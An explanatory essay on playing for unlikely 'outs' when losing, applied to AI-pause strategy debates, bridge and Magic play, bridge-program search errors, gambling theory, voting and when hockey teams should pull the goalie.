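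According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks that a pause probably won't happen, and that in many of the worlds where people can still win, they would win through Plan C. Plan C depends on people who care about alignment working inside the leading companies, so it is less likely to work if they all quit.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of a pause, a 60% chance of surviving if there is one, and a 20% chance of surviving under Plan C if there is no pause. The overall chance of survival is 24%, and Plan C supplies 18 of those 24 points. If a campaign raised the chance of a pause to 11% but lowered the chance of surviving under Plan C to 18%, the overall chance of survival would fall to 22.6%. To be worth it, the campaign would have to raise the chance of a pause by more than 4.3 points.

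If Plan C had only a 2% chance of success, and the campaign cut it by the same tenth, to 1.8%, the campaign would raise the chance of survival from 7.8% to 8.2%. Alexander and his opponents can therefore accept the same arithmetic and still disagree about the campaign, because they disagree about how likely Plan C is to succeed.

Mowshowitz respects people who think alignment is nearly impossible under Plan C, but he isn't fully convinced, and he agrees that Plan C probably accounts for a large part of humanity's chances. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He mainly disagrees with Alexander about how much SURA would hurt Plan C. He says extreme versions could hurt it, but he expects reasonable ones to help, though he isn't certain.

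He also thinks that the world as a whole should work for a pause while preparing for Plan C, but each person or group need not do both. This is a good but partial answer. Campaigners who work only on a pause take almost nothing away from Plan C if other people are preparing for it. But SURA asks those other people to quit, so the answer doesn't address the part of SURA that worries Alexander most.

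A company could also pause training without giving up the fallback. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop its frontier training runs and move the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If the pause didn't lead others to pause, the company would resume training. The company can define the pause to suit its own teams, which makes it easier to arrange than an agreement among rivals.

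In the invented example, suppose such a trial uses up some of the company's lead and lowers Plan C's chance from 20% to 19.7%. To make up for that, the trial has to raise the chance of a global pause by only about 0.7 percentage points. Irving says that Alexander's conclusions don't hold for this kind of pause, and that Alexander admits, deep in his post, that he is arguing against a weaker version.

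Irving doesn't think companies would necessarily agree more easily to a conditional pause than to an unconditional one. A conditional pause requires them to act on ambiguous evidence about what others will do, and companies tend not to act on such evidence. His own proposal has some of the same difficulty, since the company must decide whether its rivals have really followed. A pause with a fixed end date would avoid that difficulty.

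Other critics object to Plan C itself. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, points out that it starts with a race. Under the plan, the companies that care about alignment would widen their lead as much as they can, and pause among themselves only when AI is about to become dangerously powerful.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says this amounts to the cruder view that the good side must build powerful AI before the bad side does. He uses one of Alexander's older ideas against him. Alexander once recommended asymmetric weapons such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right, over violence and rhetoric, which work equally well for anyone. Racing is like violence and rhetoric in this respect, because a reckless company can also believe that it is the responsible one. If several companies follow Plan C on that belief, each speeds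 up to stay ahead of the others. Plan C is meant for surviving the race, but it would then make the race faster and leave less time for alignment.

Alexander answered that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that those companies might fail to agree, but denied that people should then press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine's soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any should do so while its enemies keep theirs.

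In another of Pace's comparisons, the government of Mexico discovers that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A second group is arming to overthrow the government before the cartels do, and promises to arrest them and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, Pace asks, should it reward the second group or arrest it too?

Each set of comparisons rests on an assumption about which worlds people can win. No higher authority could stop both armies in Ukraine, and Ukrainians are better off if Ukraine wins. The government in Pace's example can stop both groups, and it has good reason to fear either of them winning. So Alexander's comparisons fit if a pause is unlikely and a careful company could build safe AI, while Pace's fit if governments could stop everyone or if the careful company's AI would also be deadly.

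### Work that pays off if AI comes late

Some plans for unlikely worlds risk very little in the others. An August 2026 *FAQ* defends work on *reprogenetics*, which means changing or selecting the genes that children inherit. Its author hopes this work will produce many exceptionally intelligent people, who could solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction.

The usual objection to reprogenetics is that the smarter people it produces would need 15 or 20 years to grow up, and AI able to take over the world may arrive first. The FAQ concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if such AI comes within 15 years. But it argues that "we should play to our outs", and that there are few outs if AI comes in five years, unless alignment is easy. It also asks what people would do with a pause. If smarter people are the only long-term out, having them a year sooner is worth as much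 as making the pause a year longer.

The FAQ calculates how much it helps to save the world sooner. Suppose dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, and a project would cut the time needed to save the world from 50 years to 40. The project helps if AI would have arrived between those dates, which has a probability of 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5%. If the yearly chance is 10%, the gain is still about 1%, even though AI then has an even chance of arriving within seven years.

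But the gain shrinks quickly as the yearly chance rises. At 30%, which would suit someone who expects such AI around 2028, it is less than one in a million, so reprogenetics would look worthless to her if she were certain of the 30%. But if she gives a 10% chance to being wrong about how AI develops, and thinks that in that case the yearly chance is only 2%, the gain is about 0.8 of a percentage point, nearly all of it from the view she thinks unlikely. She would lose that gain if she planned only for the view she thinks most likely.

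These figures hold only if smarter people would certainly save the world. If they had a one in five chance of saving it, the gain would be a fifth as large. One person's work would also speed their arrival by much less than ten years.

The FAQ gives reasons for doubting that AI will come soon: current systems got most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and they are still much worse than people at learning from few examples and at producing good new concepts. AI has advanced since then. Buterin mentions its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, long a famous open problem in mathematics, and that counts against the claim about new concepts. But the proof doesn't rule out dangerous AI being decades away, and the argument requires only some chance that it is.

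If AI comes early, the main loss is whatever the same people and money could have done elsewhere. The FAQ argues that this loss is small because so few people work on increasing human intelligence. It asks whether you would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on human intelligence. Donors and researchers who choose separately may all pick the most important field and leave the next one almost empty, even if each has ranked the fields correctly.

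The FAQ says it leaves out reasons why raising human intelligence could increase the risk from AI. Some of the brilliant people might go into AI research and make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Reprogenetics would then lower the chance of survival in some of the late worlds it depends on.

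## Choosing one plan when several outs are possible

The player who needed End Hostilities had only one out, which Wizards of the Coast calls rare. Most losing players have several, and preparing for one may ruin their chances of winning with another. Playing for the most likely out can be the wrong plan.

In an invented example, a player will lose unless she draws card A, B or C next turn. She has a 10% chance of drawing A and a 6% chance of drawing each of the others. If she attacks now, she wins 60% of the time if she draws A and never otherwise. If she defends, she wins 60% of the time if she draws B or C and never otherwise. Attacking wins 6% of games and defending wins 7.2%, so she should defend, even though A is her most likely out.

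The best plan has the highest total chance of winning across all the open worlds, and each out is only a group of those worlds. In Hearthstone's strategy series, the tournament player Jace Garthright tells players who are behind to ask which hands they can beat and which play wins most often.

Some plays add an out without giving one up. In *In-Game Positioning*, Klomparens describes a Magic player who will die next turn to two huge creatures and a Walking Ballista, which can shoot other creatures. Her opponent has three life left. The one card in her hand can destroy any one of the three creatures. If she then draws Lightning Strike, a burn spell, she wins whichever one she destroyed. But if she destroys the Ballista, she can also win by drawing Ahn-Crop Crasher, a creature that can attack immediately for three damage, because the Ballista is no longer there to shoot it. If her remaining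 forty cards include four copies of each, destroying the Ballista doubles her chance of drawing an out from 10% to 20%.

She has to choose a single plan, because she can't see which world she is in. The plan can include instructions for later, such as "attack if he leaves no blockers", but each instruction must depend on something she will have seen by then.

### A queen that either opponent may hold

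A bridge declarer needs all four tricks in spades. She has the ace, nine, eight and six, and dummy has the king, jack, ten and seven. The only high spade missing is the queen.

If West has the queen, declarer can lead a low spade from her hand and play dummy's jack when West plays low. If East has the queen, she can lead the jack from dummy and play low from her hand when East plays low. Each of these plays is a *finesse*, an attempt to win a trick with a card lower than one a particular opponent holds.

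She can take all four tricks wherever the queen is, but each location requires a different play. If the queen is equally likely to be on either side, her chance of taking all four is 50%. Adding up the probabilities of the layouts she could win would give 100%, which is her chance only if she can see the opponents' cards.

She can do a little better than guess. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) recommends playing the other suits first, because she may learn how many spades each opponent has. If West started with three and East with two, the queen is equally likely to be any of the five missing spades, so West has it 60% of the time. "Finesse against whoever has more spades" is a single plan if she learns the count before she has to choose. If she learns nothing and decides to play East for the queen, she should play dummy's king first, keeping her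 ace to capture East's queen. This adds about 3 percentage points to her chance of success, because the king captures the queen if West has it alone.

### Trying one chance and then another

The American Contract Bridge League sets a problem where declarer can use both of her chances. She has promised to take twelve of the thirteen tricks with no trump suit, and she can count eleven. The twelfth could come from clubs if a finesse against East's queen works, which is a 50% chance. It could also come from hearts, because she and dummy have seven between them. If the other six divide three and three, which happens 35.5% of the time, dummy's last heart will win a trick.

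The Statesboro Herald advises a player who must choose between a finesse and a 3–3 break to take the finesse, since it is likelier to work. Here she doesn't have to choose. She gives up a heart trick, which she would have to lose anyway to set up dummy's last heart, and then plays the ace and king. If the hearts divide evenly, she has her twelfth trick. If they don't, she still has the club finesse. Treating the two chances as independent, the plan succeeds with probability

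0.355 + 0.645 × 0.5 = 0.678

or about 68%.

The order matters because she can lose only one trick. If she tries the finesse first and it fails, she can no longer give up a heart. A declarer who starts with her most likely out therefore wins only 50% of the time. She should start with the hearts, the less likely out, because she can still try the finesse if they fail.

When chances are independent and each can fail without harming the rest, the probability that at least one works is

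1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …

In another ACBL problem, declarer can try for a 3–3 spade break, then play the ace and king of clubs, hoping the missing queen falls, and finally finesse in diamonds. The individual chances are about 35.5%, 33% and 50%, and at least one of them works about 78% of the time.

### Strategy fusion in bridge programs

Most successful bridge programs have made the mistake of counting the missing queen as a certain win. They use a method called Perfect Information Monte Carlo sampling. Ginsberg's *GIB* (2001) describes how his program of the same name used it. The program dealt the unseen cards at random, keeping only deals that fitted the bidding and play so far. For each possible move, it solved every sample deal as if all four players could see all the cards. It then chose the move with the highest total result across the deals.

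Frank and Basin analysed what is wrong with this method in *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996; published in a journal in 1998). The program finds the best play for each sample deal separately, but a real player can't tell the deals apart, so she has to make the same play in all of them. Sampling more deals doesn't fix this error, which Frank and Basin call *strategy fusion* because the method treats many different strategies as if they were one.

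In symbols, the player wants the best plan's average over the worlds, while the program calculates the average of each world's best plan:

max over plans of Σ P(world) × P(win | plan, world) ≤ Σ P(world) × max over plans of P(win | plan, world)

In the missing queen example, the left side is 50% and the right side is 100%. They are equal only if one plan is best in every world.

An inflated estimate doesn't always lead to a bad move. Ginsberg gives an example with four lines of play. Line A works if West has the queen, line B works if East does, line C postpones the guess, and line D works wherever the queen is. The program correctly gives A and B 50% each and D 100%, but it also gives C 100% because it guesses right in every sample deal. It therefore picks between C and D at random and wins 75% of the time on average, when choosing D would always win. Without D, the program would still overestimate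 its chances, but choosing C would lose nothing.

Frank and Basin's remedy, *vector minimaxing*, lists each plan's results, one per layout, and requires declarer to play the same card in every layout she can't tell apart. It does not correct a second error, *non-locality*, which comes from judging part of the game without considering how the players got there.

Suppose a declarer faces three equally likely layouts, and her opponents know which one is real. They can steer the play left or right. If they go right, she wins only in layout 1. If they go left, she must choose between a play that wins in layout 1 and one that wins in layouts 2 and 3. The second play looks twice as good on its own, but in layouts 2 and 3 her opponents will go right, where she loses. They have a reason to go left only in layout 1, and only if she has chosen the second play. The second play therefore never wins, while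 the first wins a third of the time.

*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) tested another procedure, which deals with this by ignoring wins that informed opponents would never allow. The procedure solved more than 95% of a large set of bridge problems, compared with 66% for Monte Carlo sampling. It also exposed five errors in the expert book that supplied the problems.

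GIB had shown the same weakness. With sampling alone it solved 100 of 180 problem deals, and Ginsberg says most of its mistakes came from failing to combine several chances. He then had GIB judge each line of play by the whole set of layouts in which that line makes the contract. Human experts explain their plays similarly, for example by saying they were playing for West to have the queen.

But *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) reports that the change gained GIB only 0.1 IMPs per deal. Ginsberg puts the difference between an average club player and an expert at about 1.5 IMPs per deal. Cazenave and Ventos's program, αμ, also plays the same card in every layout, and it keeps any plan that wins in a layout where its rivals don't. On 500 evenly balanced deals, it made the contract up to 63.0% of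 the time, against 60.2% for sampling. With twice as many sample layouts, its best result was less than one percentage point ahead of sampling.

Long and colleagues explain why such a basic error does so little harm in bridge. Every card played reveals something about the hidden hands, so a program that puts off a guess often has better information by the time it has to make one. By the last few tricks, most choices no longer matter. The method does worse in poker, where the opponent's cards stay hidden until the end. In a toy version with a three-card deck, an opponent who could predict the program's play could exploit the program. Putting off a decision therefore makes sense when the player will learn something in the meantime, but not when she gives up a better option and faces the same guess later.

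Programmers still use the method. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024) makes the program wait longer before treating the cards as visible, and reports the largest gains in games where strategy fusion does the most harm. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (2026) notes that the basic method has both of the defects Frank and Basin described but still plays strongly in bridge and in skat, a German card game.

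### What else must be true if the out comes

A player who assumes an out should also assume whatever follows from it, like the earlier declarer who needed West to have the king of hearts and concluded that East had the queen of clubs. In an example from Bernard Magee Bridge (2026), declarer can succeed only if East has the king of hearts, and she also has to guess who has the ace of diamonds. East passed at the start of the auction and would have been strong enough to bid with both cards, which leaves three arrangements. If they are equally likely, West has the ace in two of them, or 67% of the time. But declarer can win only in the arrangement where East has the king, and there West is certain to have the ace.

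The Spectator Australia describes a declarer who needed East to have the ace of spades. She had passed up a chance to lead spades, which made it less likely that she had the ace, but he had very little chance otherwise. If she had it, she couldn't also have the queen of hearts, because with both she would have opened the bidding. He therefore finessed against West for the queen and made his contract.

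Such inferences can also show that an apparent out is impossible. Becker (2026) tells how a player named Besse had to take three diamond tricks. Normally the play with the best odds was a double finesse, which needed East to have the queen, ten and four. But Besse had worked out that East started with two spades, three hearts and six clubs, which left room for only two diamonds. He could now succeed only if East had just the queen and four. He played the ace and king, and the queen fell.

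Sometimes the clue is that a person's choice matters at all. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) describes an election between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if it is cheap. There is a 90% chance that it is expensive. Some voters know the cost and the rest don't, but they all want the right result.

Suppose three voters are choosing between the status quo and an alternative, and only one of them knows what the alternative costs. Ann doesn't know, and she expects Ben, the other uninformed voter, to choose the status quo. If the alternative is expensive, the informed voter will join Ben, and the status quo will win however she votes. Her vote matters only if the alternative is cheap, because then the other two disagree. So she should vote for the alternative, even though she thinks it is probably worse. But Ben can reason the same way and vote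 for the alternative too.

| What Ann and Ben do | Result if expensive (90%) | Result if cheap (10%) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote for the status quo | Right | Wrong | 90% |
| One votes for each side | Right | Right | 100% |
| Both vote for the alternative | Wrong | Right | 10% |
| Both abstain | Right | Right | 100% |

If each conditions on the other choosing the status quo, they outvote the only person who knows the answer. They could agree to vote on opposite sides, but abstaining is simpler, and Feddersen and Pesendorfer recommend it for uninformed voters in their example. Ann's first argument was valid as long as Ben voted as she expected. Her vote matters in different worlds depending on how he votes, so she can't identify those worlds without predicting his vote.

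*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (2009) found that volunteers behaved roughly as this theory predicts, although they didn't adjust fully. They did much better than the people in Esponda and Vespa's experiment, most of whom voted for the wrong colour, possibly because the volunteers could abstain, which is easier to think of than voting for the side you consider worse.

### When no out is visible

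A player who sees no outs, or only a poor one, should first look harder. A bridge column in the Tribune Chronicle (2026) criticizes a declarer who staked his contract on a 3–3 club break, a 36% chance. He cashed all his trumps and then found that the clubs had split 4–2, as they do about 48% of the time. If he had kept some trumps, he could have used one to win a round of clubs and had a good chance against that split too. The column doesn't object to relying on a 36% chance when there is nothing better, but this declarer hadn't checked whether there was.

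Players also give up on ordinary play too early. Klomparens was convinced that her deck couldn't beat a popular rival deck, so she played as though she were far behind from the first turn and took unnecessary risks. She now says a Magic player needs a miracle only if no play from their current hand can stop them from losing within two turns. A player with more time should make their future draws more useful instead of relying on one of them.

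If a losing player still can't find an out, Wizards of the Coast advises her to complicate the game. With no creatures against two, she has almost no choices. If she has two against four, her opponent might attack too eagerly and leave himself open, or hold back and give her time to draw something. So she should avoid trading creatures, even if that means taking some extra damage. The leader should want those trades, because a two-card lead is a bigger advantage at eight cards against six than at eleven against nine.

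She should also keep cards that can help only if her opponent makes a mistake. Cazenave and Ventos show how sampling programs fail to do this. In one of their deals, declarer has the king of spades and East, a defender, has the ace. The program solves each sample as if East could see the king and would always take it with the ace, so it counts the king as worthless and may throw it away. But a real East can't see the king and may not play the ace when declarer leads a low spade from dummy, in which case the king wins the trick.

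Whether to play for an opponent's mistake depends on how good the opponent is. Suppose a player has a known out that gives her a 3% chance of winning, but she can give it up to keep the position complicated. If her opponent then has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake, and she wins 40% of the time when he does, complicating the game is better because it gives her a 4% chance. Against an expert who makes such a mistake only 2% of the time, complicating the game gives her a 0.8% chance, so she should play for the known out.

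Hoping for a mistake is also risky if the player has misjudged what her opponent will do. GIB chose its bids by simulating the rest of the auction with a database of about 3,000 rules. Ginsberg explains that if the database had a foolish reply to some rare bid, GIB would make that bid often, because the simulated opponents always made a mistake in response. Real opponents had no reason to make it. A losing player can likewise expect a mistake that her opponent has no reason to make if she hasn't thought of the opponent's best reply.

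## Whether being behind calls for more risk

A losing player who complicates the game makes its result harder to predict. Gambling when behind makes sense for someone who must reach a fixed target in a game with bad odds, although even then only some gambles help. People often treat it as a general rule, but it is a mistake when the odds are good and there is time to use them.

### One large bet or many small ones

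The standard result comes from *How to Gamble if You Must* (1965), by Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. In Shepp's (2009) retelling of their problem, you are in a casino with less money than you owe, and the mafia will kill you unless you repay the full debt. Getting close to the full amount doesn't help, so the payoff is win-or-lose.

Say a gambler owes 40 units, has 20, and can bet on red at American roulette. The wheel has 38 pockets, 18 of them red, and a winning bet pays as much as she staked. If she stakes all 20 units at once, her chance of reaching 40 is 18/38, or 47.4%.

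She could instead bet one unit at a time until she has 40 units or none. If she wins each bet with probability p and loses it with probability q, her chance of getting from i units to N is

P = (1 − (q/p)ⁱ) / (1 − (q/p)ᴺ)

as long as p isn't exactly one-half. Here q/p is 20/18, i is 20 and N is 40, which gives 10.8%. The same formula works for other stakes if we count her money in bets instead of units.

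| Size of each bet | Average total staked | Chance of reaching 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 47.4% |
| 10 | 40 | 44.8% |
| 5 | 79 | 39.6% |
| 2 | 184 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 298 | 10.8% |

The middle column shows why repetition hurts. On average, the casino keeps 1/19 of every unit she stakes. With one-unit bets, she bets the same money again and again, about 298 units in all, and loses 15.7 of them on average. She always finishes with either 40 units or nothing, so her chance of success is her average final amount divided by 40. That is 4.3/40 with one-unit bets and 18.9/40 with the single large bet.

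Dubins and Savage proved that in such a game no plan beats *bold play*, which means staking everything you have, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. A bold player with 30 units stakes only the 10 she still needs, which leaves her 20 for a second try if she loses. Her chance of reaching the target is 72.3%, against 33.9% with one-unit bets.

The proof checks whether she could gain by making some other bet first and playing boldly afterwards. Let F(x) be her chance under bold play when she has x units. Suppose the other bet would leave her with s units if she won and r if she lost, so that she now has the amount halfway between them. *Bold Play is Optimal When the Trials are Unfair* outlines how to show that

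F((r + s)/2) ≥ p × F(s) + q × F(r)

whenever p is at most one-half. If she has 20 units and stakes 10 first, for example, her chance falls from 47.4% to 46.1%. A longer series of departures from bold play can't help either, since she could replace the last one with bold play at no loss, then the one before it, and so on.

Bold play isn't always the only best plan, as Shepp notes. A gambler with 15 units has a 34.2% chance of reaching her target whether she stakes all 15 or stakes 5 first and then plays boldly, because both plans stake a total of 24.7 units on average.

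The result also depends on the casino's rules. If she can stake any fraction of a unit but the house limits each bet to 10 units, a quarter of her target, she should still bet as boldly as the limit allows. If the limit is 9, bold play may no longer be best, according to *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*. Chen (2012) considers a debt that grows with inflation. Bold play is still best on even-money bets such as red, but it isn't always best at other odds, even though inflation seems to give her a reason to hurry.

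### When small stakes are better

If the wheel had no house edge, the gambler with 20 units would have a 50% chance of reaching 40 under every plan that ended at 0 or 40. She would be just as far behind, but big bets wouldn't improve her chances. So the reason to bet big at roulette is the bad odds, and being behind isn't enough by itself.

The advice reverses when the odds favor her. Suppose she wins 20 times in 38 instead of 18. One bet of 20 units then succeeds 52.6% of the time, while one-unit bets succeed 89.2% of the time. Each unit she stakes earns 1/19 of a unit on average, so she wants to stake as much in total as she can. Dubins (1998), in *Discrete Red-and-Black with Fortune-Dependent Win Probabilities*, proved that one-unit bets are best if her chance of winning a bet is never below one-half, even if that chance changes with how much money she has.

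*Two-person red-and-black with bet-dependent win probabilities* describes an equilibrium for a two-player version of the game, meaning a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. In this equilibrium, the player with the worse odds bets boldly and the player with the better odds bets timidly. A player with fewer chips but better odds should therefore keep her bets small.

The same reasoning applies to someone who is behind but improving. Suppose a gambler with 20 units wins 45% of her bets now but will win 55% once she has made ten. If she stakes everything at once, she has a 45% chance of reaching 40 units. If she instead bets one unit at a time, she loses one unit on average over the first ten bets but reaches 40 about 97% of the time. Even if practice would raise her chance of winning a bet only from 40% to 48%, she should practise first with negligible stakes and then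 make her large bet.

She needs time for this, though. If the casino closes after twenty more spins, one-unit bets can take her from 20 to 40 only if she wins all twenty. Even with a favorable 52.6% chance of winning each spin, the chance of that is about 1 in 376,000. With one spin left, she must stake everything, however good the odds are. A deadline can therefore force a player to take a large risk when she would otherwise do better to make small bets.

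### When to take the goalkeeper off

An ice hockey team normally has six players on the ice, including a goalkeeper, or *goalie*. A team that is losing near the end of a game can *pull the goalie*, replacing him with an extra attacker and leaving its own net empty.

Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used figures from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season to work out when a trailing team should pull its goalie. In normal play, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team pulls its goalie, its chance rises to 1.97%, but its opponent's rises to 4.30%. Pulling the goalie therefore worsens a team's expected goal difference.

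But teams play for points in the standings. A win is worth two points, and a loss in the normal sixty minutes is worth none, whether the margin is one goal or five. Asness and Brown count a tie after sixty minutes as 1.5 points, since the overtime winner gets two and the loser gets one.

They start at the end of the game and work backwards. Let V(S, t) be the number of points a team can expect if it leads by S goals with t seconds left and makes the best choice from then on. S is negative when the team is behind. If it pulls its goalie now, it can expect

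0.9373 × V(S, t − 10) + 0.0197 × V(S + 1, t − 10) + 0.0430 × V(S − 1, t − 10)

The three terms cover the cases where, in the next ten seconds, nobody scores, the team scores, or its opponent scores. If the goalie stays, their probabilities are 0.987, 0.0065 and 0.0065. The values at the final whistle are known, so the formulas give the best choice with ten seconds left, then with twenty, and so on back through the game.

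Pulling the goalie adds 1.32 percentage points to the chance of scoring and 3.65 to the chance of conceding. Subtracting one formula from the other shows that it is worth doing when scoring the next goal would help the team more than about 2.8 times as much as conceding it would hurt. A team one goal down with ten seconds left loses nothing by conceding, but with twenty minutes left it loses a lot, because it might well have tied the game without pulling the goalie.

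A team one goal down should pull its goalie with 6:10 left, a team two down with 13:00 left, and a team three down with 23:40 left, before the last of the three twenty-minute periods begins. A team down four or more should do it immediately. Asness and Brown estimate that this gains 0.05 points per game over never pulling the goalie, or about four points over an 82-game season. In 2015–16, two teams that missed the playoffs would have made them with four more points.

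These times depend on the scoring rates. An earlier draft mistakenly used 1.18% and 2.58% for the two empty-net rates, but gave a similar answer of 5:40. If teams that pulled their goalie scored a quarter less often than Asness and Brown assume, 1.48% of the time instead of 1.97%, the best time for a team one goal down would be about four minutes from the end. They would have to score 60% less often to justify waiting until the last minute, as most coaches then did. If both teams scored half as often in every situation, the best time would be more than twelve minutes from the end, because if the trailing team waited, probably neither team would score.

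### What teams have done since

Coaches were already moving in this direction. Yost (2018), in *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders*, says teams one goal down traditionally pulled their goalie with about 70 seconds left, but early in the 2018–19 season they were doing it with around two minutes left. That October, Dallas pulled its goalie with almost eight minutes left when it was two goals down, then conceded another and lost 4–1. Its coach, Jim Montgomery, told reporters he thought the move had worked and that his team "just didn't score" (iNFOnews, *NHL teams are pulling the goalie earlier*).

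By January 2026 the usual advice had moved further towards pulling the goalie early. In *Coaches Room difficulty of protecting leads*, Lambert (2026), a former assistant coach of three NHL teams, says the statistics support doing so with two and a half minutes left when one goal down, and with four to four and a half left when two down. That is about twice as early as the old habit, but still much later than with 6:10 and 13:00 left.

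The results so far fit the model's scoring rates quite well. Teams one goal down pulled their goalie with 1:13 left on average in 2013–14, and 13.5% of them tied the game, according to figures by the data analyst Meghan Hall in The Spokesman-Review's *Here's why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022). In 2021, up to mid-March, they pulled the goalie with 1:37 left on average, and 18.1% tied the game. Asness and Brown's rates imply that a team pulling its goalie at those times would score the next goal about 12% and 15% of the time, compared with 5% or 6% if it left the goalie in.

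Teams that pull their goalie when two goals down rarely recover. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) counts 25 successes in seven seasons, about 1% of attempts, and none for teams three down. Asness and Brown's scoring rates imply a similar chance, about 1.1%, of scoring twice without conceding for a team that waits until the last 100 seconds to pull its goalie.

Pulling the goalie also makes it easier for the other team to score, and goals into an empty net rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL* (2024). Urban Affairs' *Is it Time for NHL Coaches to Stop Pulling Their Goalies* treats such goals as evidence against pulling the goalie. It looks at 70 games involving the Edmonton Oilers in which one team pulled its goalie. Only four of those teams tied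 the game, and the teams without a goalie scored nine goals and conceded 37.

But most of those 37 goals only made a loss bigger, which doesn't change a team's points in the standings. The 70 games also include some where the team was two goals down and had almost no chance. Even at Edmonton's rates, a team one goal down with two minutes left would score next about 12% of the time without its goalie and 7% with him. Nine goals are too few to be conclusive, but they don't support leaving the goalie in.

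There is much less data on pulling the goalie with six minutes left, because teams hardly ever do it. The scoring rates come from short spells late in games, when coaches had chosen the moment and sent out their best players. Lambert says teams often wait until they have kept the puck near the opponent's goal for a while. Seattle's coach, Dave Hakstol, points out that players usually stay on the ice for about a minute at a time, so a team that pulls its goalie with three or four minutes left soon needs its second-best group. Seattle tried pulling the goalie early during a bad run in 2021 and conceded seven goals in nine attempts.

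More detailed models give different best times to pull the goalie. *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play into Account*, by Zaman and Tan, adds the puck's position and assumes that a coach who changes his mind must wait a minute to get the goalie back. In this model, a team one goal down should pull its goalie with 9:10 left if the puck is near the opponent's goal, 5:30 if it is in the middle of the rink, and only 10 seconds if it is near the team's own goal.

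Beaudoin and Swartz, in *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey*, simulated whole games, including penalties, and advise an away team at full strength to pull the goalie with about three minutes left. One reason to wait is that the opponent may take a penalty, and it is better to attack when they are a player short. They estimate a gain of 1 to 1.5 points a season, much less than Asness and Brown's four. However, they compare their strategy with what coaches were already doing, while Asness and Brown compare theirs with never pulling the goalie. The case for pulling the goalie well before the last minute is therefore strong, but the 6:10 figure is still mostly a prediction.

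Asness and Brown think coaches wait partly to protect their reputations. A coach who pulls his goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who loses 2–1 can say his players were unlucky. Because the extra goals hurt the coach's reputation but not the team's standing, he will take the risk only when the chance of success is higher than his team needs. Bankers who gamble with depositors' money have the opposite incentive.

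### Risk that doesn't help

Asness and Brown object to calling an early goalie pull a desperate gamble. It makes the final score less predictable but lowers the risk of losing, so they compare it to insurance. A plan's value depends on how much probability it moves from losing outcomes to winning ones.

A riskier bet can still fall short of that line, or it can go far past it. If the gambler with 20 units has one spin left and stakes 10 on red, she will finish with 30 or 10, and both are too little. If she puts all 20 on a single number, she has a 1 in 38 chance (2.6%) of finishing with 720. Her average loss is the same as if she put all 20 on red, where her chance of winning is 47.4%. The single number is much riskier and much worse for her because most of what she could win is money she doesn't need.

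If she owed 720 units, the single number would be the better bet. With bold play on red, she would have to double her money five times and then win the rest, which works only about 2.1% of the time.

Similarly, when a baseball game is tied and the home team is batting in the last inning, one run wins the game and any others make no difference. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) uses this case to show that scoring the most runs on average may not be the best strategy. Suppose one approach has a 40% chance of scoring a single run, and a more ambitious one has a 25% chance of scoring four. The ambitious approach averages 1 run against 0.4, but the team should choose the other because it is more likely to score the winning run.

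In Magic, playing to an out can look reckless or timid. Craig Jones looked reckless when he aimed Char at his opponent, and a player who holds back a creature in case she draws End Hostilities looks timid, but both made the play that would work best if they drew the right card. If the second player attacked with everything because she was losing, she would take more risk and be worse off if she drew End Hostilities.

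## What to maximize when every chance is tiny

A gambler will easily care about the difference between a 47% chance and an 11% chance. Someone choosing between a 0.1% and a 0.2% chance of survival may feel that both are zero, although the second is twice as high. In his "Death with Dignity" post, Yudkowsky proposed measuring progress by humanity's *log odds* of survival, partly so that people facing such small chances would keep working.

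### Counting in bits

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4. Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2 the unit is a *bit*, and every doubling of the odds adds one:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

An even chance has log odds of 0 bits, a 1% chance has −6.63 and a 0.1% chance has −9.96. Going from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 1.00 bits and going from 1% to 2% adds 1.01, but the second step adds ten times as much probability.

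| Chance before | Chance after gaining one bit | Percentage points gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A bit adds the most to the chance of success, about 17 percentage points, when it raises that chance from 41% to 59%. Yudkowsky wrote that he fought hardest when he thought humanity's chances of survival were around 50%, because effort mattered more then. Now, he joked, a project that doubles those chances "from 0% to 0%" still earns one bit.

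People can often agree on how many bits something is worth without agreeing on how bad the situation is. One commenter imagined someone picking a combination lock without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit is worth about 3.3 bits, because it makes a random guess ten times as likely to work. That is true whether the lock has three dials and she is nearly done, or it has ten and she has hardly begun.

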